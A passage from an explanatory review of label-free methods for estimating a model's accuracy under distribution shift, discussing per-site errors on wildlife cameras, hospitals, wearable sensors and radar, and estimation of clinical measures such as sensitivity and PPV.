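| Target set | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed relation |
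|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from one hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments, online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, everyday photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| TerraIncognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

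The relation can be reversed on 77% of the X-rays and still be strongly positive overall. Suppose model A is right on 80% of that subset and 50% of the remaining X-rays, while model B is right on 78% of the subset and 80% of the rest. B is less accurate than A on the subset, but its overall accuracy is 78%, compared with 73% for A.

The subsets aren't just collections of hard cases. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, and in random subsets it stayed strongly positive. When they chose the X-ray subset using one family of network designs and tested it on another, the reversal weakened but didn't disappear. They attribute the reversals to spurious features, which raise accuracy on source data and lower it on these subsets.

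However, the subsets are the most unfavourable selections the algorithm could find using the labels, not actual sites. The percentages therefore show how much a strong overall relation can hide, not how often the relation is reversed at a hospital or camera. Four of the seven target sets come from a single place, so a site's own accuracy can hide the same problem among its patients or photographs.

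A real site could still resemble one of these subsets. In the X-ray data, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lung lining) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). A hospital that specialised in such patients might get the worst results from the model with the best source accuracy. The agreement line might not show this, because a spurious feature could lead the models to make the same mistakes, as it did in the experiments of Liang and colleagues.

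### Averages over many test sets

Researchers often report the mean absolute error (MAE) over many test sets instead of the error for one pool. Overestimates and underestimates can't cancel in the MAE because it ignores their signs. In the three-hospital example, the MAE is 7.7 points, while the pooled error is 0.8 points.

But the MAE can still be low when the error at one hospital is large, especially if there are many other hospitals. If the vendor added 17 hospitals with errors of 1 point each, the MAE would fall to 2 points, but the estimate for hospital 3 would still be 15 points too high. The MAE also doesn't show whether the errors are overestimates or underestimates. It usually counts every test set equally, whereas a pool counts every case equally. A large hospital can therefore dominate the pooled figure, while a group of small hospitals can dominate the MAE.

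A large number of test sets can also suggest more variety than there is. Some of the averages that Garg and colleagues report cover many distorted versions of the same photographs. These averages show how well an estimator works under blur and noise, but not how well it works across different hospitals or cameras.

Some published figures involve both kinds of averaging. The iWildCam errors that Baek and colleagues report, for example, are averages over 157 models, but each model's error is for one pool of 48 cameras. Overestimates at some cameras can cancel underestimates at others before the researchers take absolute values, so the MAE could be low even if the error at every camera were large. Judging an estimator for single sites requires the signed error at each site and the number of cases that error is based on.

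### Sampling error at a small site

Estimates from fewer cases vary more by chance. ATC's estimate is a proportion, so with n independent cases and a share p of them at or above the threshold, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an estimate near 80%, this is 4 percentage points with 100 images, 1.3 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. With 194 photographs, the median per camera in iWildCam, it is 2.9 points.

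AC varies less than ATC because it averages confidences, which differ less from each other than the zeros and ones that ATC counts. In the earlier example of a new hospital, 75% of cases have a confidence of 0.98 and 25% have 0.50. With 100 cases, the standard error is 2.1 points for AC and 4.3 for ATC with a threshold between the two values. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that AC's standard error with n cases is at most 1/(2√n), or 5 points with 100 cases. They also note that earlier studies tested such methods on thousands or tens of thousands of cases at a time, while people who monitor a model in use often have only hundreds.

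Their paper gives a confidence interval for AC. It treats each prediction as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with a probability equal to the model's confidence. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution generalized to let each coin have a different bias. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For the 100 cases above, AC's estimate is 86% and the interval runs from about 80 to 91%. This interval is for the model's accuracy on those 100 cases. Accuracy on future patients is less certain, because the next 100 could include more hard cases.

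To test the intervals, Kivimäki and colleagues simulated confidence scores and made each prediction correct with a probability equal to its score. The scores were therefore perfectly calibrated, apart from chance variation. In batches of 100 to 500 cases, the 95% intervals contained the actual accuracy about 95% of the time.

The intervals are calculated from the confidences alone, so they account for chance but not for bias. If a model is 10 points overconfident on average, the interval is centred about 10 points too high. Overconfidence can also make the interval narrower, since a prediction with a confidence near 1 adds almost no uncertainty. Collecting more unlabelled cases narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value.

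A second simulation shows how large the omitted error can be. The researchers trained a logistic regression, which can only separate two classes with a straight line, on data with a curved boundary. They calibrated it on 25,000 further cases. On batches of 500 cases with the same mix as the training data, AC was off by 1.4 points on average. The researchers created a covariate shift by raising the share of hard cases from 20% to 60%. The model's accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, but AC still estimated about 79%. A Poisson binomial interval around that estimate would extend less than 4 points either way. For gradient-boosted trees, which can follow a curved boundary, AC's average error stayed at about 1 point.

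Sampling error also affects how to interpret test results from small sites. In the 100-case example, even if the confidences were perfectly calibrated, the estimate would typically differ from the actual accuracy by 2.8 points. An error of 5 points at a camera with 100 photographs is therefore only weak evidence that the estimator is biased there, while an error of 15 points would be strong evidence. In a pool of 10,000 photographs, chance alone would almost never produce an error of even 5 points.

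### Images that resemble each other

All these calculations assume independent cases. Photographs that a camera takes seconds apart resemble each other, and so do patches from the same tissue slide, so each new one adds less information. If the scores of any two cases have an average correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This follows from a formula that Sanderink uses for the variance of an average of correlated scores. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 photographs are worth about 20, and no number of further photographs with the same correlation could raise that above 20. The standard error of an ATC estimate near 80% would be 9 points instead of 1.3.

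In Camelyon17, the 85,054 target patches come from ten slides. If the correlation were 0.1 between patches from the same slide and zero between slides, they would give about as much information as 100 independent patches. An ATC estimate near 80% would then have a standard error of 4 percentage points for the hospital's slides in general. The Poisson binomial interval would be too narrow because it assumes the patches are independent.

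Sanderink also studied small, dependent groups directly, using stocks instead of images. Each day, a model ranked up to 100 AI-related US stocks by their expected return over the next 20 trading days, and a second model predicted how wrong each stock's rank would be. These predictions were somewhat informative for single stocks, with a correlation of about 0.19 with the actual ranking errors.

Averaging the predicted errors over all the stocks on a given day barely helped identify the days when the ranking failed, although it should have. A randomly chosen bad day had a higher average predicted error than a randomly chosen good day about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. AC, ATC, DoC and disagreement between models, adapted to the stocks, scored between 44% and 53%. On the batches of 10,000 distorted photographs, the same four methods scored at least 99.8% at telling batches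 where the model was less accurate from those where it was more accurate.

One explanation is that stocks respond to the same market forces, so their errors don't average out. A camera with a few bursts of nearly identical photographs would have a similar problem. Another is that the relation between inputs and returns had changed, which no estimator can detect from inputs alone. When Sanderink kept the photographs fixed and shuffled their labels, every label-free method scored exactly 50%. The stock groups were also much smaller than the batches of photographs. Sanderink did not test small groups of independent images, a test that would have separated the effect of group size from that of correlation.

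## What do tests on cameras, regions and single hospitals show?

An estimator's errors at different sites can cancel out when the sites are pooled, so the best evidence about single sites comes from tests that score an estimator at one site at a time. Such tests are rare. The largest comparison of label-free methods ranks models instead of measuring errors, and some of the clearest error figures for single sites come from tests with people wearing motion sensors and with a radar on the Chinese coast.

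### Ranking models in ODP-Bench

Yu and colleagues released *ODP-Bench* in October 2025. It contains 1,444 trained models, 29 shifted test sets and ten label-free methods. They call a method effective on a test set if the method's scores have a rank correlation above 0.7 with the models' true accuracies.

The table gives the correlations for four of the methods. These correlations measure how well each method ranks models, but not how large its errors are. "Agreement" is the method based on agreement-on-the-line.

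| Test set | Target data | ATC | Agreement | COT | COTT | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificially corrupted photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW | Five world regions, pooled | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 4 |
| iWildCam | 48 cameras, pooled | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0 |
| TerraIncognita | Four camera locations, averaged | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0 |
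| Camelyon17 | One hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2 |

Of the 29 sets, average thresholded confidence (ATC) is effective on 19 and agreement on 20, but neither is effective on iWildCam, TerraIncognita or Camelyon17. Most methods do well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies tested most often. But natural shifts aren't always hard. Nine of the ten methods are effective on NICO++, which shows objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift in NICO++ is mostly covariate shift, because a new background doesn't change what the object is.

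The FMoW figure covers five regions together. ATC ranks the models in nearly the right order of average accuracy over those regions, but a model near the top could still be a poor choice for Africa. The TerraIncognita figure of 0.37 is an average over four camera locations, so the value could be about 0.37 at every location, or 0.9 at one and −0.3 at another.

On Camelyon17, a correlation of −0.64 means that models with higher accuracy estimates from agreement tended to be less accurate. A hospital that chose a model this way would probably have done worse than by choosing at random. Yet when Baek and colleagues tested a different collection of models at the same hospital, agreement's average error was less than half of ATC's. A method's average error on one collection of models is therefore a poor guide to how well it will rank the models in another.

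Confidence optimal transport (COT) did best on Camelyon17, where the balanced patches suit it. The other effective method there was the dispersion score, which measures how far apart the network places images it assigns to different classes. Its correlation was 0.75 on Camelyon17 but 0.27 on iWildCam. No one could have known from the unlabelled images alone which of the ten methods to trust.

Earlier studies often compared only models of the same design and found correlations above 0.95. Yu and colleagues mix designs, which is harder and closer to a real choice between products. They describe their score for difference of confidences (DoC) as the change in mean confidence alone, but the full DoC estimate starts from the model's source accuracy. The low correlations for DoC, such as 0.17 on FMoW, are therefore weak evidence against the full estimate.

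How well the methods work also depends on the models being tested. On the four picture styles of PACS, the average correlation over the ten methods was 0.55 with standard training and between 0.57 and 0.62 with four training methods designed to cope with shifts. Most methods, though not ATC, ranked versions of a large vision transformer less well than versions of a smaller network. ATC also did better on models pretrained without labels, while agreement did best on models pretrained with labels.

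Yu and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble must be calibrated for agreement to rank models well, as the theory for repeated training runs requires. The ensemble was much worse calibrated on RxRx1, which contains cell images from different laboratory batches, than on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. Agreement still ranked the models better on RxRx1 (0.98, compared with 0.93). Calibration is evidently not necessary for ranking, though an accuracy estimate taken directly from the agreement rate would depend on it.

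### Groups that a spurious feature misleads

Three of the test sets contain only the subgroup on which models usually do worst. The Waterbirds target set shows waterbirds against land backgrounds, and the CelebA set shows blond men, whom the model should recognise as blond. The CheXpert set contains 661 chest X-rays of ill women. Each correlation covers 30 models.

| Subgroup | ATC | Agreement | DoC | COT |
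|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.83 | −0.96 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.92 |
| Ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.75 | −0.79 |

COT's near-perfect reversal occurs because every picture in such a subgroup has the same true label, so the class mix is very different from that of the source data. Suppose 20% of the source pictures show waterbirds and the models are always fully confident. A model that recognises half of the waterbirds on land predicts "waterbird" for 50% of the pictures. COT allows that label for only 20%, counts the other 30% as errors and estimates 70% accuracy. A better model that recognises 80% of these waterbirds gets an estimate of 40%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that COT was not designed for such a change and include this case to show where the method fails.

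The suspected problem with the other methods is the model's overconfidence. In the CelebA source data, most people with blond hair are women, so a model can learn to use sex as a clue to hair color. It may then classify blond men as "not blond" with high confidence, and a method that relies on confidence counts those predictions as correct.

To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues returned to PACS and scored the models on one category at a time. These subsets also contain a single class, but they lack a strong spurious feature. The correlations stayed between 0.74 and 0.88 for ATC and between 0.68 and 0.92 for agreement. Having only one class is therefore not enough to make these methods fail, and the spurious feature is the likelier cause. However, the difference could also come from PACS having more classes, more models and a different kind of shift. The test also left out COT, for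 which the single class is the problem.

### Do similar models explain the low correlations?

Rank correlation can also be low because the models hardly differ in accuracy, even if the estimates are close. If an estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points across models, the rank correlation will be about 0.95 when the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.69 when it is 3 points, and 0.30 when it is 1 point (assuming normal distributions and unrelated errors). ATC's different results on CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17 could therefore arise even if its errors varied by the same amount on both.

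Yu and colleagues saw this effect on one NICO++ target set, where ATC had a correlation of 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it rated highest. Eight of those ten really were among the ten best, so someone using ATC would probably have picked a good model.

This can't be the whole explanation for Camelyon17. Random errors in the estimates pull a correlation toward zero but not far below it, and with 90 models, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2. The correlation of −0.64 for agreement therefore points to a systematic error. Accuracy at that hospital also varies widely, even between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

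It is harder to tell whether near-identical models explain ATC's correlation of 0.37 on the wildlife cameras. The 30 models at each TerraIncognita location are six combinations of network design and pretraining, each trained with five random seeds. If the combinations had clearly different accuracies, and ATC had ranked them perfectly but ordered the five seeds within each at random, the correlation would still have been 0.97. Near-identical models can therefore explain a value of 0.37 only if the six combinations also had similar accuracies. With the same combinations and number of seeds, ATC's correlation was 0.71 on PACS and 0.91 on Office-Home. The 1,444 models are public, so anyone could check whether those at each camera location were unusually alike by measuring the spread of their true accuracies.

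### The missing camera-by-camera test

No published study appears to give the estimation error for each iWildCam camera or each FMoW region. The FMoW error that Garg and colleagues report for ATC is an average over regions and years.

The closest work is *Suitability Filter* (2025), which gives a yes-or-no answer for each part of a dataset. It defines a model as suitable if the model's accuracy on the user's data is no more than a chosen margin below its accuracy on source test data. For FMoW, the researchers treated 30 subsets of shifted data as hypothetical users. They paired each subset with 210 combinations of source subsets, which gave 6,300 experiments but only 30 different sets of target data. The yes-or-no answer can also be correct when the accuracy estimate is far off. If a model needs 50% accuracy to count as suitable and has 52%, an estimate of 75% still leads to the right decision.

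A researcher could run the missing test on existing images by taking one model trained on the source cameras and estimating its accuracy separately at each of the 48 target cameras. The results would include the signed error and the number of photographs for each camera, and repeating the test with other models would show whether the same cameras always have large errors. The estimates could be compared with two simple baselines, which assign every camera either the model's source accuracy or the estimate for the whole pool. An estimator that can't beat both adds nothing at a single camera. The results would also show whether the largest overestimates occur at the cameras where the model is least accurate.

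Labeling errors can complicate such a test on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues point out that many of its labels were assigned to whole video sequences. If an animal walks out of view, the last frames may be empty but still be labeled with its species, and a model that correctly answers "empty" is marked wrong. An estimator could then seem to overestimate accuracy at a camera with many such frames. Miller and colleagues used the output of an automatic animal detector to reduce the problem.

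A real user could also estimate accuracy from far more unlabelled photographs per camera than the test set provides, although many of them would be near-duplicates. According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), one camera can take 10,000 pictures in a month, while the median number per camera in iWildCam is 194.

### Cameras with a handful of photographs

*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the true accuracy of its own method, LADDER, and eleven others at the worst target camera. LADDER trains a separate classifier for each source camera. At a new camera, it gives more weight to the classifiers from cameras whose photographs look similar. LADDER doesn't estimate accuracy, but methods that do would have to estimate accuracies like these in a camera-by-camera test.

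That figure was 0% for all twelve methods in all five training runs. Cameras with very few photographs can produce such a result. If a model is right half the time and a camera has three independent photographs, the model will get all three wrong one time in eight. With ten such cameras, there is a 74% chance that the model scores 0% on at least one.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only the cameras that had at least 50 photographs. This kept 35 of the 48 cameras and 42,477 of the 42,791 photographs. The 13 excluded cameras had 314 photographs in total, about 24 each, so they barely affect the pooled accuracy but strongly affect the worst-camera figure.

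Tiny cameras are only part of the explanation, however, because even after the exclusion no method averaged more than 2% at its worst camera.

| Method | All photographs | Mean of the 35 cameras | Worst of the 35 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.3% | 33.3% | 0.2% |
| LADDER | 61.7% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

With LADDER, an estimate that was exactly right for the pool would be about 60 points too high at the worst camera. If that camera's photographs were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 20% would almost never get 50 of them wrong in a row. That result would be more likely if the 50 photographs came from a few visits by one unfamiliar animal, so the 60-point gap may reflect those visits more than the model's future accuracy at that camera.

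The cutoff of 50 photographs is arbitrary. LADDER's mean accuracy over the remaining cameras was 51.5% with a cutoff of 25, 50.0% with 50, 47.8% with 100 and 51.6% with 200. These differences are small compared with the differences between cameras. A test of estimators should still report cameras with few photographs separately, because estimation errors on them are hard to interpret. With three photographs, the measured accuracy can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so an estimate of 50% is always at least 17 points off.

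In LADDER, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.2% when Jiang, Zhang and colleagues calculated one set of weights from the pooled data of all the target cameras instead of a separate set for each. This result concerns classification, but an accuracy estimator that uses only pooled data also loses the differences between cameras.

On FMoW, LADDER raised accuracy on the whole target set from 46.7% to 50.2%, but accuracy in the worst region rose only from 30.7% to 31.5%. The gap grew from 16 to almost 19 points, so an accurate estimate for the whole set would overstate accuracy in that region by more with LADDER than without it.

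### One wearer at a time

Wearable sensors provide a test in which each site is one person. A model that recognises activities such as walking from a motion sensor can fail when the wearer moves the watch to the other wrist or straps the sensor on the wrong way round. Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, uses ATC to decide whether an automatic correction has solved the problem. In the study's test of this step, the procedure is as follows:

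1. Try all 48 ways of reordering and reversing the sensor's three axes, and keep the one that makes simple statistics of the wearer's data, such as the average direction of gravity, most similar to those of the training data.
2. Recalculate the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals.
3. Apply ATC to the wearer's corrected data, with a threshold set on labelled data from the training group.
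4. If the estimated accuracy is too low, stop using the predictions and ask the wearer to put the sensor back in place.

Tang tested this on 65 people whose data the models had not seen, with 2,202 changes of sensor position and three models for each change. In 292 of these changes, the data came from a sensor on the opposite side of the body. In another 135, they came from a second recording, for which the wearers had reattached some of the sensors themselves. Most of the others (1,748) used a sensor on a different part of the body, where reordering the axes can't help because the movement is different.

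Tang counts a correction as successful if it brings accuracy to within 10 points of the same model's accuracy for that person with the sensor in its original position. The correction succeeded in 84% of cases where the sensor switched sides and 71% where it was re-attached, but in only 1% where it moved to another body part.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| ATC's average error, opposite side | 22.6 points | 6.9 points |
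| ATC's average error, re-attached sensor | 21.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Chance that a success gets a higher estimate than a failure | 69% | 93% |

The same estimator's error for a typical wearer thus fell from more than 20 points to between 7 and 9 once the axes were corrected. Tang reports no average error for the moves to another body part, which make up almost four-fifths of the test. Estimates for those moves were usually low, which is appropriate because the model's mean accuracy after correction was only 27%.

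Tang also tried a simple rule that keeps the correction if the estimate is within 10 points of the model's accuracy on the training group. The rule kept 85% of the successful corrections and rejected 95% of the failures. Mean accuracy was 83% in the cases it kept and 28% in the others. By these percentages, roughly one in five of the corrections the rule kept had failed, because failures were much more common than successes in this test. The share would be smaller among users who rarely move a sensor to another part of the body.

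Hospitals can learn from this design even though their scans have no axes to reorder. ATC became useful for a single wearer only after Tang identified and removed a specific physical cause. The correction also needed varied data. On one dataset, corrected accuracy was 85% with 256 short recordings drawn at random from a person's day, but 50% with 256 consecutive ones, which covered about 21 minutes. Consecutive recordings include few activities, and a burst of photographs may similarly show only one animal.

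### One radar, hour by hour

In November 2026, Zang, Lin and colleagues published a study of changing conditions at a single site, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. They used 71 recordings from one radar at Yantai in eastern China, each 65.5 seconds long and made about an hour apart. Over three days in 2022, the radar observed two steel buoys and passing cargo ships while the sea ranged from fairly calm to rough. The researchers also added echoes of a simulated target.

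Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on part of a single recording, and tested each on the other 70 recordings, which gave 560 test cases. Most cases had low error rates, so a plain average would mainly reflect the easy ones. They instead grouped the cases by true error rate, averaged the absolute estimation errors within each group, and then averaged across groups to get a balanced error. For example, if an estimator were off by 1 point in 90 easy cases and by 50 points in 10 hard ones, its ordinary mean absolute error would be 5.9 points, but its balanced error would be 25.5 points.

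| Method | Balanced error, 2 classes | Balanced error, 5 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Importance weighting by confidence | 32.0 points | 36.0 points |
| DoC | 31.5 points | 35.1 points |
| ATC, maximum confidence | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| POT | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| TPOT | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The confidence-based methods did worst in the hours when the detectors failed most often, because the detectors' confidence stayed high even when they misclassified waves as targets or targets as waves. An operator most needs a warning in those hours. With two classes, most of POT's individual errors were below 10 points.

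POT and TPOT perform the same calculations as COT and its thresholded version, COTT, although they are presented as new methods. POT's penalty for giving a case a certain label is the largest difference between the model's probabilities and that label, which always equals COT's penalty of 1 minus the label's probability. The results are therefore further evidence about COT, from a new kind of data.

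A detector that reports too few targets must be wrong in a certain share of cases, however confident it is, as in the earlier example of COT. Zang and colleagues also prove that POT's estimated error rate must be at least half of that share, which helps explain POT's success. By contrast, an estimate based on average confidence could be close to zero.

This reasoning requires the true class mix to stay the same, which is plausible here because the buoys don't move and the same radar covers the same stretch of sea every hour. The same calculation ranked models almost exactly backwards on waterbirds against land, where the class mix had changed completely. A radar at a port where traffic varies during the day would be a harder case, and so would a hospital that sees more disease than the source hospitals.

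The size of the advantage may also depend on how the researchers trained the detectors. They trained each one on less than a minute of data from one sea state, so a change in the waves was a large shift. A detector trained on many different hours would probably make fewer confident mistakes, leaving less for POT to correct. Every test case also comes from the radar that supplied the training data, so the errors of 2 to 10 points apply to new conditions at the same site, not to a second radar on another coast.

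## How well do the methods estimate clinical measures at a hospital?

Most of the tests so far compare an estimate with a model's accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 95% accurate but finds none of the ill patients. Most doctors would prefer a model that finds 40 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly classifies 95 of the 950 healthy ones as ill, even though its accuracy is only 89.5%.

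To see the difference, doctors look at the confusion matrix, which counts the correct and incorrect predictions separately for ill and healthy patients. The second model has 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 95 false positives and 855 true negatives. Several measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as ill. Here it is 40/50 = 80%.
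- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it classifies as healthy, 855/950 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of "ill" predictions that are right, 40/135 = 30%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "healthy" predictions that are right, 855/865 = 99%.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It doesn't depend on the cutoff between "ill" and "healthy", so a model with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the cutoff a hospital uses. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) therefore also reports sensitivity at the cutoff where specificity is 95%.

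### Estimating the confusion matrix

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, extended average thresholded confidence (ATC) and difference of confidences (DoC) to the whole confusion matrix. Their version of ATC, called CM-ATC, treats "ill" and "healthy" predictions separately:

1. Among the source cases that the model classifies as ill, find the threshold for which the share scoring above it equals the source PPV. Find another threshold for the "healthy" predictions, using the source NPV.
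2. At the new hospital, take the share of "ill" predictions above their threshold as the estimated PPV, and the share of "healthy" predictions above theirs as the estimated NPV.
3. Multiply these shares by the number of predictions of each kind to get the four counts.
4. Calculate sensitivity, specificity or any other measure from the counts.

Suppose the model classifies 100 of 1,000 patients as ill, and the estimated PPV is 60% and the estimated NPV is 98%. That gives 60 true positives, 40 false positives, 882 true negatives and 18 false negatives. The estimated sensitivity is 60/78 = 77%, and the estimated accuracy is 94%.

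CM-DoC replaces the thresholds in steps 1 and 2 with offsets. It estimates PPV as the source PPV minus the fall in mean confidence among "ill" predictions, and estimates NPV the same way from the "healthy" predictions. For AUC, both methods repeat the calculation at 100 cutoffs.

When most patients are healthy, a small error in the estimated NPV can cause a large error in the estimated sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on a few missed cases among hundreds of confident "healthy" predictions. If the true NPV in the example were 96% instead of 98%, there would be 36 false negatives instead of 18. Accuracy would fall only from 94.2% to 92.4%, but sensitivity would fall from 77% to 63%.

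### Chest X-rays from three institutions

Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on three public collections of chest X-rays: CheXpertPlus from Stanford, PadChest from a Spanish hospital, and ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained three models on each collection, one each for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then applied each of the nine models to the other two collections, which gave 18 tests on data from a new institution.

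The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 points on held-out images from a model's own collection and about 5 points on the other two collections. The table gives the average absolute errors, in percentage points, when a model is moved to another collection. The "direct" methods treat each measure as if it were accuracy. To estimate sensitivity, for example, direct ATC sets its threshold so that the share of all source cases above it equals the source sensitivity.

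| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| ATC, direct | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| CM-ATC | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| DoC, direct | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| CM-DoC | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

CM-ATC was the best method overall, and its error in estimating accuracy was less than half of ATC's. But its estimates were off by an average of 10 points for sensitivity and 15 for PPV, the two measures that matter most when disease is rare. Flühmann and colleagues conclude that confusion-matrix methods reliably predict clinically relevant measures under distribution shift, which seems too generous for these two measures. CM-DoC had the largest errors of any method for sensitivity and AUC.

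Results on a model's own collection did not indicate this, since every version of ATC and DoC estimated PPV there to within 1 point on average. The table gives only averages over the 18 moves, not the errors at single institutions.

The "true" values in such tests can be wrong too, because software extracted many of the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates the effect of label errors when a language model does the labelling. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the labels correctly identify 90 of them but also mark 45 healthy patients as ill. A diagnostic model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% could then have a measured sensitivity anywhere from 63% to 100%, depending on how many of its mistakes coincide with those in the labels.

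### A misleading artefact

Flühmann and colleagues also created their own shifts, using the Stanford images and the model for pleural effusion. They drew two vertical white bars on some of the X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars matched the diagnosis, appearing if the patient had an effusion and not otherwise, so the model could learn to rely on them. In the test sets, the share of matching images ranged from 0 to 100%.

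As the bars became less reliable, the model got worse and every estimate fell, but not by enough. The estimates were too high when fewer than 80% of the images matched and too low when more did. ATC's and CM-ATC's estimates were the closest to the true values. In the invented example with the scanner marker, ATC's estimate stayed exactly right under a shift like this because errors and low-confidence cases increased at the same rate. With these X-rays, errors increased faster than low-confidence cases.

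### When the disease is rarer

All the methods failed when Flühmann and colleagues changed only how common the disease was. About 38% of the source patients had an effusion, and they resampled the test images to vary the share with an effusion from 5% to 95%. The estimates from ATC and DoC were close to the truth at 38% and became worse as the share rose or fell from there.

For example, the model from the start of this section has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at any prevalence. At a source hospital where 38% of patients are ill, its PPV is 83% and its NPV is 88%. As an extreme case, suppose it gives the same confidence to every "ill" prediction and the same confidence to every "healthy" one. At a new hospital where only 5% of patients are ill, the confidence within each group of predictions can't change, so CM-ATC and CM-DoC still estimate a PPV of 83% and an NPV of 88%.

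| | True value at 5% prevalence | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 52% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| PPV | 30% | 83% |

The estimated accuracy is nearly right, but the estimated PPV would lead a doctor to expect five of every six "ill" predictions to be correct, when fewer than one in three are. As in the earlier clinic example, the estimates would be right if covariate shift had made "ill" predictions rarer.

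Real errors should be smaller than in this extreme case, because false alarms usually get lower scores than true detections, so the average score among "ill" predictions falls as the disease gets rarer. The direct methods, by contrast, would correctly leave the estimated sensitivity near 80% here, but would wrongly leave the estimated PPV near its source value. Flühmann and colleagues' test showed the same pattern, with the direct methods doing better on sensitivity and specificity and the confusion-matrix methods doing better on PPV, though still with large errors.

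### What a local prevalence estimate adds

The estimated confusion matrix in the example implies that 22% of the new hospital's patients are ill, so local records suggesting a figure near 5% would reveal the error.

The hospital can also use the 5% prevalence to make a better estimate, because under prevalence shift the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the source. Out of 1,000 patients, the model will predict "ill" for 80% of the 50 ill patients and 10% of the 950 healthy ones. These counts give the correct confusion matrix and the PPV of 30%.

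Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) build a full procedure on this idea in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. The hospital first estimates its prevalence from medical records, epidemiological studies or the unlabelled data, then recalibrates the model for it. Suppose a calibrated score of 0.8 means that 80% of source patients with that score are ill. If prevalence falls from 38% to 5%, every patient's odds of illness shrink by a factor of about 12, so only 26% of patients with that score are ill.

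When prevalence falls, every probability should move toward "healthy". Ordinary temperature scaling can't make this correction because, with two classes, it moves each probability toward or away from 50%. Godau and colleagues therefore add a separate constant to each class's raw score. They fit the constants and the temperature on labelled source data, weighting the classes as in importance weighting under prevalence shift.

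They also replace accuracy with expected cost, which lets a hospital weight each kind of mistake by how bad it considers that mistake. If missing an ill patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model in the example has a cost of 10 × 10 + 95 = 195 per 1,000 patients. The model that classifies everyone as healthy has a cost of 500, despite its 95% accuracy.

Godau and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 medical tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They measured each model on balanced data and then made the most common class up to ten times as common as the rarest. Accuracy differed between the balanced and unbalanced data by up to 18 points without recalibration and up to 41 points with it. Expected cost, calculated with the new prevalences, remained a reliable estimate. Recalibration also improved decisions, reducing the cost by 25% on average when all mistakes counted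 equally. These results held when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong.

Such mistakes affect PPV more than accuracy. If 10% of the hospital's patients were ill instead of 5%, the example model's accuracy would still be about 89%, but its PPV would be 47% instead of 30%.

The larger limitation is that Godau and colleagues created their shifts by resampling, so the images within each class stayed the same. If a new scanner reduced sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the procedure would still use 80%. The researchers call validation on data from the new environment indispensable.

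### Separate corrections for each class

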